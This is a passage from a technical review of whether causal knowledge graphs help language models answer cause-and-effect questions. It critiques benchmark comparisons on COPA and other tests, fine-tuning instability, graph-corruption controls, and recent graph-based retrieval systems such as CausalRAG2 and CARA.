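The agent visits less than 0.04% of the graph per question, compared with more than 4% for exhaustive search. However, its accuracy on the search-engine questions is poor because it wrongly answers "no" to 109 of the 223 questions whose answer is "yes". For 80 of these 109, the cause or the effect is missing from the graph, at least in the same wording. A better search could not fix those 80 errors, but a larger graph or more flexible matching might.

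A path can also be weak evidence that a causal claim is true. On the search-engine questions, the agent found one for 51% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones, though there were only 40 false claims. The gap was much wider on the word pairs, where the agent found a path for 61% of the true pairs and 5% of the false ones, perhaps because many of the false pairs have little connection of any kind.

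The agent can follow links backwards, which lets it undo a wrong turn and improves accuracy overall, but also creates some false paths. For example, it can go forward from smoking to lung cancer, then backward to asbestos, and wrongly conclude that smoking causes asbestos. Exhaustive search makes this kind of error more often, with 22 false "yes" answers on the word pairs compared with the agent's 4.

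Blübaum and Heindorf present the paths as explanations that a reader can verify. They searched the web for evidence on the agent's most probable path for each question. They judged 53% of the paths correct and 20% wrong for the search-engine questions, and 64% correct and 11% wrong for the word pairs. The rest were borderline. Backward links accounted for 16 of the 23 wrong paths for the search-engine questions. One path connects Xanax to hiccups through anxiety and stress, although Xanax treats anxiety. Readers who check the path can catch such errors, which they could not do if the answer were only "yes".

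The paths can also supply text for a language model to read. Blübaum and Heindorf gave the paths' source sentences to UnifiedQA, a fairly small question-answering model. Its accuracy on the word pairs rose from 49.7% to 56.6%, mainly because it stopped answering "yes" to nearly everything, but its accuracy on the search-engine questions fell from 72.2% to 66.2%. GPT-4 scored higher than the agent on both sets without using the graph.

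### Generating facts on demand

No graph has an entry for every situation. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, therefore trained a language model on ATOMIC to write new entries. COMET starts from GPT, an early model that predicts the next word of a text. It receives the first item and the relation of a triple and learns to produce the second item:

loss = −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | all earlier words), summed over the words of the second item

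In one triple, PersonX goes to the mall (first item) because of the intention (xIntent) "to buy clothes". If COMET gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.6. Masked-word training partly trains a model to predict the wording of templates, but this loss counts only the words that complete the fact.

Crowdworkers judged 77.5% of COMET's first-choice answers plausible for events that were not in its training data, compared with 86.2% of the answers that people had written for ATOMIC. They accepted about 90% of COMET's statements about intentions but only 53% of those about what happens to PersonX as a result of an event, a weakness that matters for causal questions.

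COMET accepts any description of an event, so it doesn't need to match the words to entries in a graph. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi (2019), in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering*, give the example of Kai, who "managed to keep his temper in check" as things got out of control. No graph is likely to contain that event, but COMET can infer that Kai stays calm and wants to avoid trouble. However, COMET lacks two of the main advantages of retrieval. Its inferences have no source, so a reader can judge whether they sound right but cannot trace them to evidence, and correcting them means retraining the model.

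Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi used a version of COMET based on GPT-2 to answer SocialIQA questions in a zero-shot test. COMET writes several inferences about the situation, then scores each answer by how much more likely an inference makes it:

score = average of [log P(word | inference, question) − log P(word | question)] over the answer's words

The subtraction stops the model from choosing answers such as "happy" just because they are common. In one question, Jesse drives Ash to the airport, and the model must predict how Jesse feels afterwards. COMET infers that Jesse wants to go home, which makes the right answer, "drained", more likely.

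The best GPT-2 model without ATOMIC scored 42.4%. COMET scored 49.0% when it judged the answers directly and 52.6% when it also used its own inferences. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from training on ATOMIC, and only 3.6 points came from generating inferences for each question. Generating more inferences didn't help on the development questions, where graphs with an average of 83 items did no better than graphs with 11.

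Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, tested COMET's facts on COPA. For a question about a cause, COMET generated what the person intended or needed beforehand, and for a question about an effect, it generated what followed. A separate language model then scored how likely each answer was when one fact at a time was added to the question. It kept each answer's best score and chose the answer that scored better.

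COMET's facts raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points across eight language models. The best combination reached 69%, compared with 53% for the best model without added facts. But the test used only 100 development questions, and other kinds of added text worked nearly as well. Fragments of up to five words from Google's counts of common phrases raised accuracy by 7.5 points, less than three questions short of COMET's gain, and facts generated by the language models themselves raised it by 4.4 to 7.8 points.

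The starting scores may also be too low. In the published description, the program joins the premise to a possible cause with "As a result" and to a possible effect with "The cause for it was that", which is backwards. If the program did this, part of the gain may come from facts that made up for a confusing prompt.

Shwartz and colleagues then asked crowdworkers about added facts that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They used five tests, leaving out COPA because it was too small. Most of the facts were relevant and correct, but the workers considered only 40% of them helpful in answering the question. For COMET's facts, the share was between 20% and 34%, depending on the test. An added fact can evidently improve an answer even if a person wouldn't accept it as a reason for that answer, perhaps because some of its words make the right option more probable.

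## The case that the gains come from something else

Models given graph knowledge nearly always outscore the same models without it in the same set of experiments, but some score lower than the models without it did in other researchers' experiments. The best RoBERTa-large that Hosseini and colleagues trained on a graph scored 85.7% on COPA. Other researchers got between 86% and 90% from RoBERTa-large without a graph.

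### One untreated model, many scores

All of these scores are for COPA's 500 test questions.

| Model | Experiments by | Fine-tuned on | Untreated | Best with graph knowledge or cause-effect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Hosseini and colleagues | COPA | 74.1% | 85.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Han and Wang | COPA | 86.3% | none tested |
| RoBERTa-large | Kavumba and colleagues | COPA | 87.7% | none tested |
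| RoBERTa-large | Li and colleagues | COPA | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | Dalal and colleagues | Balanced COPA | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | Li and colleagues | Balanced COPA | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | Li and colleagues | COPA | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| BERT-large | Han and Wang | COPA | 69.5% | none tested |
| BERT-large | Hosseini and colleagues | COPA | 75.5% | 79.9% |
| BERT-large | Kavumba and colleagues | COPA | 76.5% | none tested |
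| BERT-large | Li and colleagues | COPA | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| BERT-large | Li and colleagues | Balanced COPA | 80.0% | 80.6% |

All four RoBERTa-large rows use the same published model, so the 16-point range in their scores comes from differences in fine-tuning. That range is wider than any gain the table shows from using a graph.

The gap is widest for RoBERTa-base, where Dalal and colleagues' model without added facts scored 28 points below Li and colleagues' with the same training questions. One likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Dalal and colleagues used 0.001, a hundred times the highest rate that Kavumba and colleagues tried for RoBERTa. Steps that large can destroy much of what a model learned in pre-training. Even with facts from CauseNet, Dalal and colleagues' best score was 59.2%, no higher than the 59.6% that RoBERTa reached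 in Kavumba and colleagues' tests without seeing the premise.

The same learning rate may have distorted their WIQA result, which looked like the best evidence for retrieval. Dalal and colleagues also list a score of 73.8% for BERT, an older model, without added facts. The gain from adding facts as sentences is about 6 points over that score, instead of 13.

The evidence for the graphs is slightly stronger with BERT-large. With GLUCOSE, it beat every BERT-large fine-tuned on ordinary COPA without a graph, but it answered only about ten more questions correctly than the best of them. Li and colleagues got the same score without a graph by fine-tuning on Balanced COPA, which has twice as many questions as ordinary COPA.

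### How a fine-tuning run fails

Researchers usually repeat a run with different random seeds. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), the randomness comes from the starting weights of newly added layers, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that changing only the seed can change scores substantially, especially on small datasets.

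In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined why some fine-tuning runs fail. They count a run as failed if the model ends up no more accurate than always giving the most common answer, which on COPA would be about 50%. In their failed runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, or −log 0.5, which is the loss of a model that gives two options equal probability. Training passes a correction signal, the gradient, from the top layer down to the bottom one. In the failed runs, the gradient almost vanished on the way, so the lower layers had almost nothing to learn from.

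Fine-tuning is more likely to fail on small datasets, mainly because training is shorter. Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets down to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT-large on each with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed after the usual three passes through the data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across all three. Three passes through COPA's 500 training questions, in batches of 16, take fewer than 100 steps. In one successful run that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the gradients stayed small for the first 70 steps.

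Their remedy is to train for longer and to take smaller steps at the start. Part of this comes from a correction that the standard recipe for BERT leaves out:

step size at step *t* = α · √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Here α is the nominal learning rate. The correction reduces the step size to 15% of α at step 10 and 31% at step 100, so it slows down all of a short run.

Failed runs could explain part of the gain in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, where the eight untreated RoBERTa-large runs had a spread of 11 points. A single run stuck at 50% would produce a spread of 9 or 10 points and leave the other seven averaging 77.5%. Two such runs would push the spread to 14 or 15, which is too much. Outright failure therefore probably accounts for only about 3 of the 11.6 points. (The published spread on the easy questions is just 1 point, which would rule out even one failure, but it is too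 small to fit the other figures and may be a misprint.)

The other seven runs would still be about 10 points below the average that Kavumba and colleagues got, so the settings were probably poor as well. Hosseini and colleagues chose the settings using about 50 held-out questions, so each question was worth 2 points and it was easy to make a bad choice.

Graph training may have helped simply by making the model easier to fine-tune. Mosbach and colleagues mention earlier work in which training on a different task first also made fine-tuning more stable. If other training has the same effect, the causal content of the triples may not matter. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this by training a model on other text.

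Supporters can reply that BERT-base, a smaller model in which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability, still gained 4.1 points on COPA from Li and colleagues' cause-effect pairs. Failed runs probably do not explain that gain, but chance could, since the gain amounts to about 20 questions.

### What better fine-tuning can do without a graph

*Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) directly compares knowledge graphs with better fine-tuning. Although the title mentions causal inference, the tests cover general commonsense questions. The method groups training questions that have the same right answer. For example, "What has metal wings?" and a question about a fast but expensive way to send small cargo both have the answer "airplane", so the model trains on them together to preserve its existing knowledge about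 airplanes.

The experiment used RoBERTa-large and varied the share of CommonsenseQA's training questions that the model was trained on. SAFE was the best of the six graph-based systems compared.

| Share of training questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAFE (with graph) | Better fine-tuning (no graph) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.7% | 36.5% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 20% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
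| 50% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 100% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 74.5% |

With 5% of the training questions (a few hundred), better fine-tuning added about 27 points and the graph added about 7. COPA has roughly as few training questions, so a weak fine-tuning method could easily make a model seem to know less than it does on that test too. But on the full training set, the graph-based system was 3 points ahead, and adding it to the better fine-tuning method helped at every training-set size. Better fine-tuning therefore replaces much of the graph's benefit when examples are scarce, but less of it when they are plentiful.

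### Practice at taking the test

Some graph training closely resembles the test, as when Li and colleagues trained models to rank cause-effect pairs. They report no zero-shot COPA scores for the models without this training, but the trained models can be compared with each other. After training on the same 100,000 pairs, ALBERT-large scored 68.2%, BERT-large 70.2%, RoBERTa-large 82.2% and ALBERT-xxlarge 86.4%. If most of the knowledge came from the pairs, these scores should be closer together. Stronger models may learn more from the same pairs, but an 18-point gap between two sizes of ALBERT suggests that most of the knowledge was there before this training.

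Kavumba and colleagues' zero-shot scores give a rough baseline for BERT. BERT-base scored 66.4% in their test and 67.8% after training on the pairs, a difference of seven questions. BERT-large went from 65.0% to 70.2%. The two studies scored answers differently, so these gains are approximate, and they include whatever the models learned from practising the format. Training the models to rank pairs with no causal content, such as neighbouring sentences from a story, would show how much practice alone helps, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

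Practice at choosing answers can't explain every gain, however. Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT-large to predict masked words, which gives no such practice, and it still improved by about 4 points.

### Corrupting the graph

A system with a graph could also score better while making little use of the graph's facts. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested for this by damaging the graph in two systems that combine BERT-base with ConceptNet. For each possible answer, each system takes the part of the graph that mentions things in the question and the answer, condenses it into a vector, and joins this to BERT's vector for the text.

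Raman and colleagues trained both systems on the real graph, froze their weights, and corrupted the graph before testing. The table shows results for MHGRN, the more accurate of the two. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| no graph in training or testing | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| real graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| relations swapped between triples | 53.4% | 67.3% |
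| links moved to unrelated items | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| all but 10 links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| graph vector replaced by zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |

Removing almost the entire graph left nearly all of the system's 6-point advantage on OpenBookQA intact. Replacing the graph vector with zeros still left an advantage of 4.4 points. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from an effect of training, perhaps because the added network changed how BERT learned.

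On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each of these corruptions removed all or most of the gain. Its questions were built from ConceptNet, so the graph is much more likely to contain the relevant fact. Together, the two results suggest that such a system uses a graph's facts when they fit the questions closely, and can improve for other reasons when they don't.

Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping accuracy high. With these replacements, the system scored 55.5% on CommonsenseQA, keeping about half of the original gain. This result is weaker evidence that the system ignores meaning, because the program's reward depended on right answers, and its choice of false relations could have hinted at those answers.

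People did not find the real graph very useful either. Three raters scored the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it got right, and gave them about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### Injecting random facts

Corrupting a graph after training can't show whether a model trained with a false graph from the start would have done just as well. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, tested this on five published systems, which normally find facts that match each text and feed them to the model during fine-tuning and testing. They replaced the matching facts with random ones from the same graph, and in some experiments with random numbers. They ran each version with five seeds. All scores in the table are F1.

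| System and task | No added facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| ERNIE, classifying what a phrase refers to | 73.6% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| LUKE, finding answers in a passage | 90.9% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.3% |

On all three tasks, random numbers gave at least 85% of the gain that matching facts gave. Fu and colleagues suggest that the facts act as noise, which helps as varied training examples do, by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. However, the scores without added facts come from earlier papers, so these gains may rest on weak comparisons, as the COPA results do.

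Fu and colleagues got better results with simpler facts, such as describing Grumpy Cat, a famous pet, only as a cat and an animal. Matching facts of this kind beat random ones by 3.9 points on FewRel, a test of identifying relations in text, but by only 0.4 points on the task used for ERNIE in the table.

None of these are causal questions. The systems also add facts during fine-tuning, whereas Hosseini and colleagues and Li and colleagues finished training on their graphs beforehand. The result applies most directly to Dalal and colleagues, who supplied facts during both fine-tuning and testing but did not try random facts from CauseNet. Random facts might have produced some of the same gain on WIQA, where any added sentence could discourage the model from answering "no effect".

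### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) tried to measure which facts a model takes in. They studied ERNIE and K-Adapter, which had been trained on facts from Wikidata, a general knowledge graph. Their method compares each item's vector before and after that training. It trains a small network to reproduce the new vector by mixing the old vectors of the item and its neighbours in the graph. If a neighbour makes up more than 10% of the mix, the method counts the triple linking it to the item as learned.

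By this standard, both models learned only about 20% to 30% of the triples, and K-Adapter learned almost no dates of birth or death. The number of training sentences containing a fact had almost no correlation with whether the models learned it. Hou and colleagues retrained K-Adapter on only the 10% of its training sentences that matched learned facts, and its scores on two tests of classifying what a phrase refers to changed by 0.1 points or less. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but this result is good evidence that most of the training sentences were unnecessary.

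The experiment also offers some evidence in favor of knowledge graphs. Removing the learned facts hurt performance much more than removing the others, so the models did benefit from some of the facts they were given. A small, well-chosen part of a graph might be enough, which fits the good results from GLUCOSE's 70,000 sentences.

A learned fact helps little with new questions if the model can't draw conclusions from it. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, trained a BERT-base model from scratch and paused at 20 points. At each point they added 20 statements such as "A bird can fly" to a batch of training text and updated the model once. They then checked whether the model had become more confident that a robin can fly. For comparison, they measured the change in its confidence in a wrong completion from a related category, such as fish.

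Training on the statements raised the probability BERT gave them. By the end of pre-training, though, it raised the probability of the right conclusion no more than that of the wrong one. Training on the statement that birds can fly even raised the probability that a robin is a fish more than the probability that it is a bird. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT learns commonsense knowledge from words that occur together, not by reasoning from one fact to another.

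If triples work the same way, a sentence about Tracy falling and breaking an arm would help mainly with questions that use similar words. But one update is very little training, and these facts are about categories and properties rather than causes. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the same model judged 89% of such conclusions correctly, even when it had to supply the category itself. Fine-tuning on COPA could likewise teach a model to use stored facts that it had not previously connected.

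### Hard questions and zero-shot gains

Supporters usually answer sceptics by pointing to gains from graph training on COPA's hard subset. Those gains count against word cues as the explanation, but they may still reflect comparisons with weak baselines. Hosseini and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored 83.3% on the hard subset with GLUCOSE, but their table also lists 85.3% for Kavumba and colleagues' model without graph training. BERT-large scored 74.2% with GLUCOSE, while Kavumba and colleagues reached 74.4% by fine-tuning it on Balanced COPA without a graph.

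Zero-shot gains are more convincing because they involve no fine-tuning run that could have failed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, masked-word training on ATOMIC helped only on SocialIQA. If extra training helped in general, the gains should have appeared on more than one test, so ATOMIC's content is the most likely explanation. But SocialIQA's questions were based on ATOMIC's events, just as CommonsenseQA's were based on ConceptNet. The clearest evidence that a model uses a graph's content therefore comes from tests built from that graph, and COPA was not built from any of these graphs.

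### A cleaner experiment

A fair test of training on triples needs four versions of one model, all fine-tuned on the same questions:

- the untreated model
- the model after training on ordinary non-causal sentences, with the same number of words as the triples
- the model after training on triples whose effects have been shuffled
- the model after training on the true triples

Shuffling should swap effects only between triples with the same relation. For example, "Tracy accidentally fell. As a result, Tracy breaks an arm" might become "Tracy accidentally fell. As a result, Tracy gets a promotion." The templates, the vocabulary and the number of times each effect appears stay the same, and only the link between cause and effect is lost. To show that the links matter, training on the true triples needs to improve answers more than training on either the shuffled triples or the ordinary sentences.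 The second comparison is needed because training on shuffled triples might do harm by teaching the model falsehoods.

Other methods need equivalent controls. A model trained on cause-effect pairs should be compared with one trained to rank neighbouring sentences that have no causal connection. A model that uses retrieved facts should be compared with one given facts that belong to other questions, in both training and testing.

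*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* reports that the best of many runs scores well above the average run, so each version should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, including low learning rates and longer training. Researchers should also report failed runs separately, so readers can see whether a higher average comes from better answers or from fewer failures.

Small gains take many runs to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, an experiment needs about 35 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, but Hosseini and colleagues used eight. The test also needs enough questions, however many seeds are used. If two models disagree on 15% of questions, detecting the same difference takes about 3,000 questions, so COPA is too small, though the much larger e-CARE is not.

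## The case that large models no longer need the graphs

Even if a clean experiment showed that causal triples improve BERT, current models might gain nothing from them. Writers seldom state the obvious, but even a rare statement appears many times in a large enough collection of text. Current models are trained on far more text than BERT was, so they may already have learned most everyday causal knowledge.

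COPA scores fit this view. Without a graph, they rose from about 75% with BERT-large to 92% with ALBERT-xxlarge, which gained almost nothing from cause-effect pairs. By 2023, Dalal and colleagues considered the test solved for the largest models. COPA therefore has little room left to show a benefit from a graph.

### Newer models against older models with a graph

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, made a more direct comparison on about 700 questions from CommonsenseQA. They built a graph for the test and tried six ways of supplying facts from it to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also tested newer and larger models without the graph.

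| Model | Graph | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | six lookup methods | 42.1% to 51.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 73.8% |
| Gemma 9B | none | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | none | 84.6% |

All six methods helped Llama 2, by 3 to 12 points. But Llama 3.2, a later model with one-seventh as many parameters, scored higher without a graph than Llama 2 did with one. Llama 3 8B scored 35 points higher than Llama 2 7B, which is about the same size. Better pre-training raised scores far more than the graph did, even though the graph was made for this test.

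Yuan and colleagues suggest that commercial models may already have learned enough commonsense knowledge. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they gave graphs only to models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o might have gained from the graph too, though probably not much, since people score only about 89% on CommonsenseQA.

### ACCESS: giving a model the right causal link

If models had fully absorbed everyday causal knowledge, they should know that falling leads to pain and that winning leads to celebrating. Vo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *ACCESS*, built a small graph of such general links and used it both to test models and to help them. They made it from GLUCOSE, the collection of explanations of children's stories:

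1. Software grouped events that mean the same thing. "A person need cash" and "a person need to get money" both went under the abstract event "a person need money".
2. Ten annotators corrected the groups and gave each one a name.
3. Software proposed causal links between the groups. Some came from GLUCOSE's own explanations, and others from statistical tests of which events occur in the same stories.
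4. Three annotators voted on each link. If they couldn't agree, they read the stories it came from and voted again.

The annotators accepted only 39.6% of the 2,862 links that came from GLUCOSE's explanations. A link that holds in one story often doesn't hold in general, and the software's grouping probably added errors. The finished graph has 725 abstract events and 1,494 causal relations.

Vo and colleagues first tested four models on pairs of abstract events without any context. They mixed the 1,494 causal pairs with 1,000 random ones, and the models had to classify whether the first event causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. GPT-4o-mini got an F1 of 55.9% and Llama 3.1 8B got 41.3%. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 7B got 32.6% and 31.6%, no better than guessing (33.0%).

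These scores count against the idea that models of this size know everyday causes and effects thoroughly. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, since GPT-4o-mini is the small version of a model from 2024. The task is also stricter than it looks, because an event counts as a cause only if the effect follows directly and would not commonly happen otherwise. A model could reasonably apply a looser standard.

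The second experiment used 480 questions about GLUCOSE stories. The model reads a story, then picks the sentence or sentences that give the cause or effect of an event in it. Vo and colleagues made the task harder by rewording the stories, so that matching words would help less, and by replacing the event in the question with its general form, so that "Amy gets a job in a bank" became "a person gets a job". In the version with graph knowledge, the prompt also contained the causal relation between the two relevant abstract events. For Amy, that could be "needing money causes a person to get a job".

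The table gives F1 without and with the relation. F1 falls if a model picks too many sentences.

| Model | Original story | Reworded story | Reworded story, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% → 88.7% | 72.0% → 88.7% | 55.4% → 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.8% → 55.6% | 41.8% → 52.1% | 42.1% → 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.1% → 56.1% | 48.7% → 53.3% | 52.4% → 55.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.9% → 60.1% | 55.3% → 63.2% | 53.7% → 66.3% |

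Every score rose by 3 to 17 points. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the four models, gained the most on both sets of reworded stories, whereas in CausalBERT stronger models gained less. This is the best evidence for giving causal graphs to newer models.

It is also a very favourable test. The questions come from the same stories and human explanations as the graph, so a matching relation was likely to exist. Vo and colleagues also took the right relation directly from ACCESS, so the model was never given a wrong one. Including the relation that needing money causes people to get jobs nearly gives away the answer, because the model only has to find the sentence about money. A useful control would name the same two events without linking them causally. If scores rose just as much, the original prompt would be helping mainly by directing the model to the right sentence.

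Finding the right relation for a new question would be much harder. A program would have to turn the event in the question into one of the 725 abstract events, and GPT-4o-mini did this badly. It generalised both "Amanda feels excited" and "He is scared" to a person feeling an emotion, and "Tom works hard" to a person doing something. When Vo and colleagues grouped events using its generalisations, more than 40% of the events in an average group did not belong there.

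### Drawing the graph from the model's own knowledge

A model may have learned a causal link and still fail to use it. In *Causal-Audit*, Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this without any outside source. They had the model write a small causal graph for each question, check it, and then answer from it. The questions ask whether a change makes an outcome more or less likely.

The model starts from the change and proposes up to three direct effects, marking each as an increase or a decrease. It keeps the two effects most relevant to the outcome and repeats the process for up to four steps. The model then checks each link by asking whether the effect would change if the cause were removed or reversed, and gives the link a confidence score. A path's score is the product of its links' scores, and the system drops any path below 0.6. For example, it drops a path with two links scored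 0.8 and 0.7, because their product is 0.56. Multiplying the signs along a path shows whether it predicts more or less of the outcome, as in the WIQA diagrams. The system then weighs the remaining paths against each other.

Lan and colleagues tested this on 100 questions derived from CauseNet and 212 WIQA questions, none of which had the answer "no effect". They left out the paragraphs that accompany the WIQA questions.

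| Model | WIQA: direct answer | WIQA: reasoning step by step | WIQA: Causal-Audit | CauseNet: direct answer | CauseNet: reasoning step by step | CauseNet: Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.1% | 37.7% | 65.1% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 44.3% | 54.7% | 60.4% | 66% | 69% | 79% |

The method adds no outside facts, so its gains must come from knowledge already in the models or from the extra computation. This supports the view that models of this size contain more causal knowledge than their direct answers suggest. It also fits the proposal by Hwang and colleagues that training on a graph mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already contains.

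The size of the gains is uncertain. Lan and colleagues report the best of several attempts, which inflates scores, especially when there are only two possible answers. Mistral's 31.1% on WIQA is far below the 50% it would get by guessing, so it was probably misreading the questions. Causal-Audit begins by restating each question in a standard form, and that step alone could account for much of Mistral's improvement. On the CauseNet questions, Llama gets only two more right with Causal-Audit than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Lan and colleagues do not compare their method with retrieval, so it is unclear whether looking up the links in a graph would have worked better.

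### Building a graph from documents

Most everyday facts do not change, but a model's training data cannot include a company's new accident report or a paper published last week. Several recent systems therefore build a new graph from the documents a question is about. In *CausalRAG*, a simple example, a language model turns the documents into a graph, and the system finds the three items closest to the question and follows their links for up to three steps. The model then picks out the causal paths, summarises them, and answers from the summary.

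In large collections, a search like this tends to stay among closely connected items and miss a relevant cause described elsewhere. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRAG2*, try to solve this problem by adding shortcuts between distant topics. Their system does the first three steps in advance and the rest when a question arrives:

1. A language model extracts items and links from the documents, and the system merges different names for the same item.
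2. A standard algorithm divides the graph into modules, which are groups of closely connected items, and combines these into larger modules. The model writes a summary of each.
3. The model reads pairs of summaries from distant modules and judges whether a causal connection is plausible. If it is, the system adds a shortcut called a causal gate. The gate doesn't record which side is the cause.
4. For each question, the system finds the three items and the three module summaries that match it best, using both meaning and shared words.
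5. From these starting points, the system explores the graph and always follows the most promising link next.
6. The model reads the resulting part of the graph as a table and keeps only what lies on a causal path between the question and a possible answer.
7. The model answers using the text attached to what remains.

The fifth step ranks each item by a score:

gain = *s* · γᵗ · *w*

Here *s* measures how well the item matches the question, *t* is the number of steps from the starting point, γ is a number below 1 that lowers the score with each step, and *w* is larger for gates than for ordinary links. Suppose two items both have *s* = 0.6 and lie two steps away, with γ = 0.8. An ordinary link with *w* = 1 scores 0.6 × 0.64 × 1 = 0.38, while a gate with *w* = 1.5 scores 0.58, so the system goes through the gate first.

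Wang and colleagues tested their system with GPT-5 nano, a small model, on questions about academic papers from five fields and on five general question sets, mostly about facts from Wikipedia and the web. The table shows the average F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, for each group of five. LeanRAG is a rival system that uses a graph but has no causal step.

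| Method | Questions about academic papers | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| no documents | 17.0% | 7.7% |
| plain retrieval | 33.8% | 8.3% |
| CausalRAG | 36.7% | 24.1% |
| LeanRAG | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| CausalRAG2 | 39.8% | 39.6% |

On the academic papers, most of the benefit came from giving the model the documents. Plain retrieval raised the score by about 17 points. Beyond that, CausalRAG and CausalRAG2 each added a smaller gain, of 3 and 6 points respectively. LeanRAG added 4 without looking for causes, so the causal parts of CausalRAG2 may be worth only about 2 points.

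The gains over plain retrieval look much larger on the general questions, but the baseline there is suspicious. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, plain retrieval scored 6.7%, while the model without any documents scored 14.4%. Plain retrieval should not lower the score that much, so the 31-point advantage of CausalRAG2 is probably due in large part to a badly set up comparison. LeanRAG is a fairer baseline, and CausalRAG2 beats it by 8.5 points.

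Neither group of questions is mainly about causes and effects. Wang and colleagues use "causal" for any logical dependency or sequence of events that a text describes, a much broader meaning than in COPA or CauseNet. Their results show that this kind of structure can help a model find and combine evidence, but not that it improves answers to causal questions in particular.

### How well current models find causes in a text

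Systems that build graphs from documents depend on a language model to read the causal links correctly. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, tested this ability on 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagram and asked the model to reconstruct it from the text. They told the model only how many items to include. The average diagram has 25 items and 37 links.

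Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 53.5%. GPT 5.2 scored 51.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 50.1%, GLM 4.7 49.3% and Kimi K2 47.1%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.5%. Scores on the papers that mention the fewest of their diagram's items were roughly half those on the papers that mention most of them. Giving the models the names of all the items barely helped, so the main difficulty was working out the links between them.

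The errors were mostly omissions. About 85% of the links that Claude Opus 4.5 drew counted as valid because either the original diagram or the text supported them, but it recovered only about 31% of the links in the original diagrams. Part of this gap reflects differences in judgement, because a long paper supports many reasonable diagrams and recovery was measured against only the original one. Still, a system that builds its graph this way could easily miss the link that a question depends on.

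Wang and colleagues cite this research as evidence that language models identify causes reliably, because the models reversed the direction of a link in fewer than 1.1% of cases. That figure covers only the links the models found, and they missed most links in the same experiments.

### CARA: evidence that changes the answer

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARA*, also describe their system as causal, but it searches existing graphs of products, scientific papers and biomedical facts rather than building a causal graph or looking for causes and effects. It counts a piece of evidence as causal if adding it makes the question easier to answer and removing it makes the question harder. If the question is which medicine a patient should avoid, "Allergy: amoxicillin" passes this test even though it shares no words with the question, while a note listing the patient's current medicines fails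 despite sharing many.

Three copies of an agent explore the graph separately, each choosing whether to search the whole graph or look at an item's neighbours. A language model scores each neighbour from 0 to 1 on how much it would add (*c*), how much would be lost without it (*e*) and how well it continues the path so far (*p*). The final score is the average of *p* and the mean of *c* and *e*, so *c* = 0.8, *e* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4 give 0.55.

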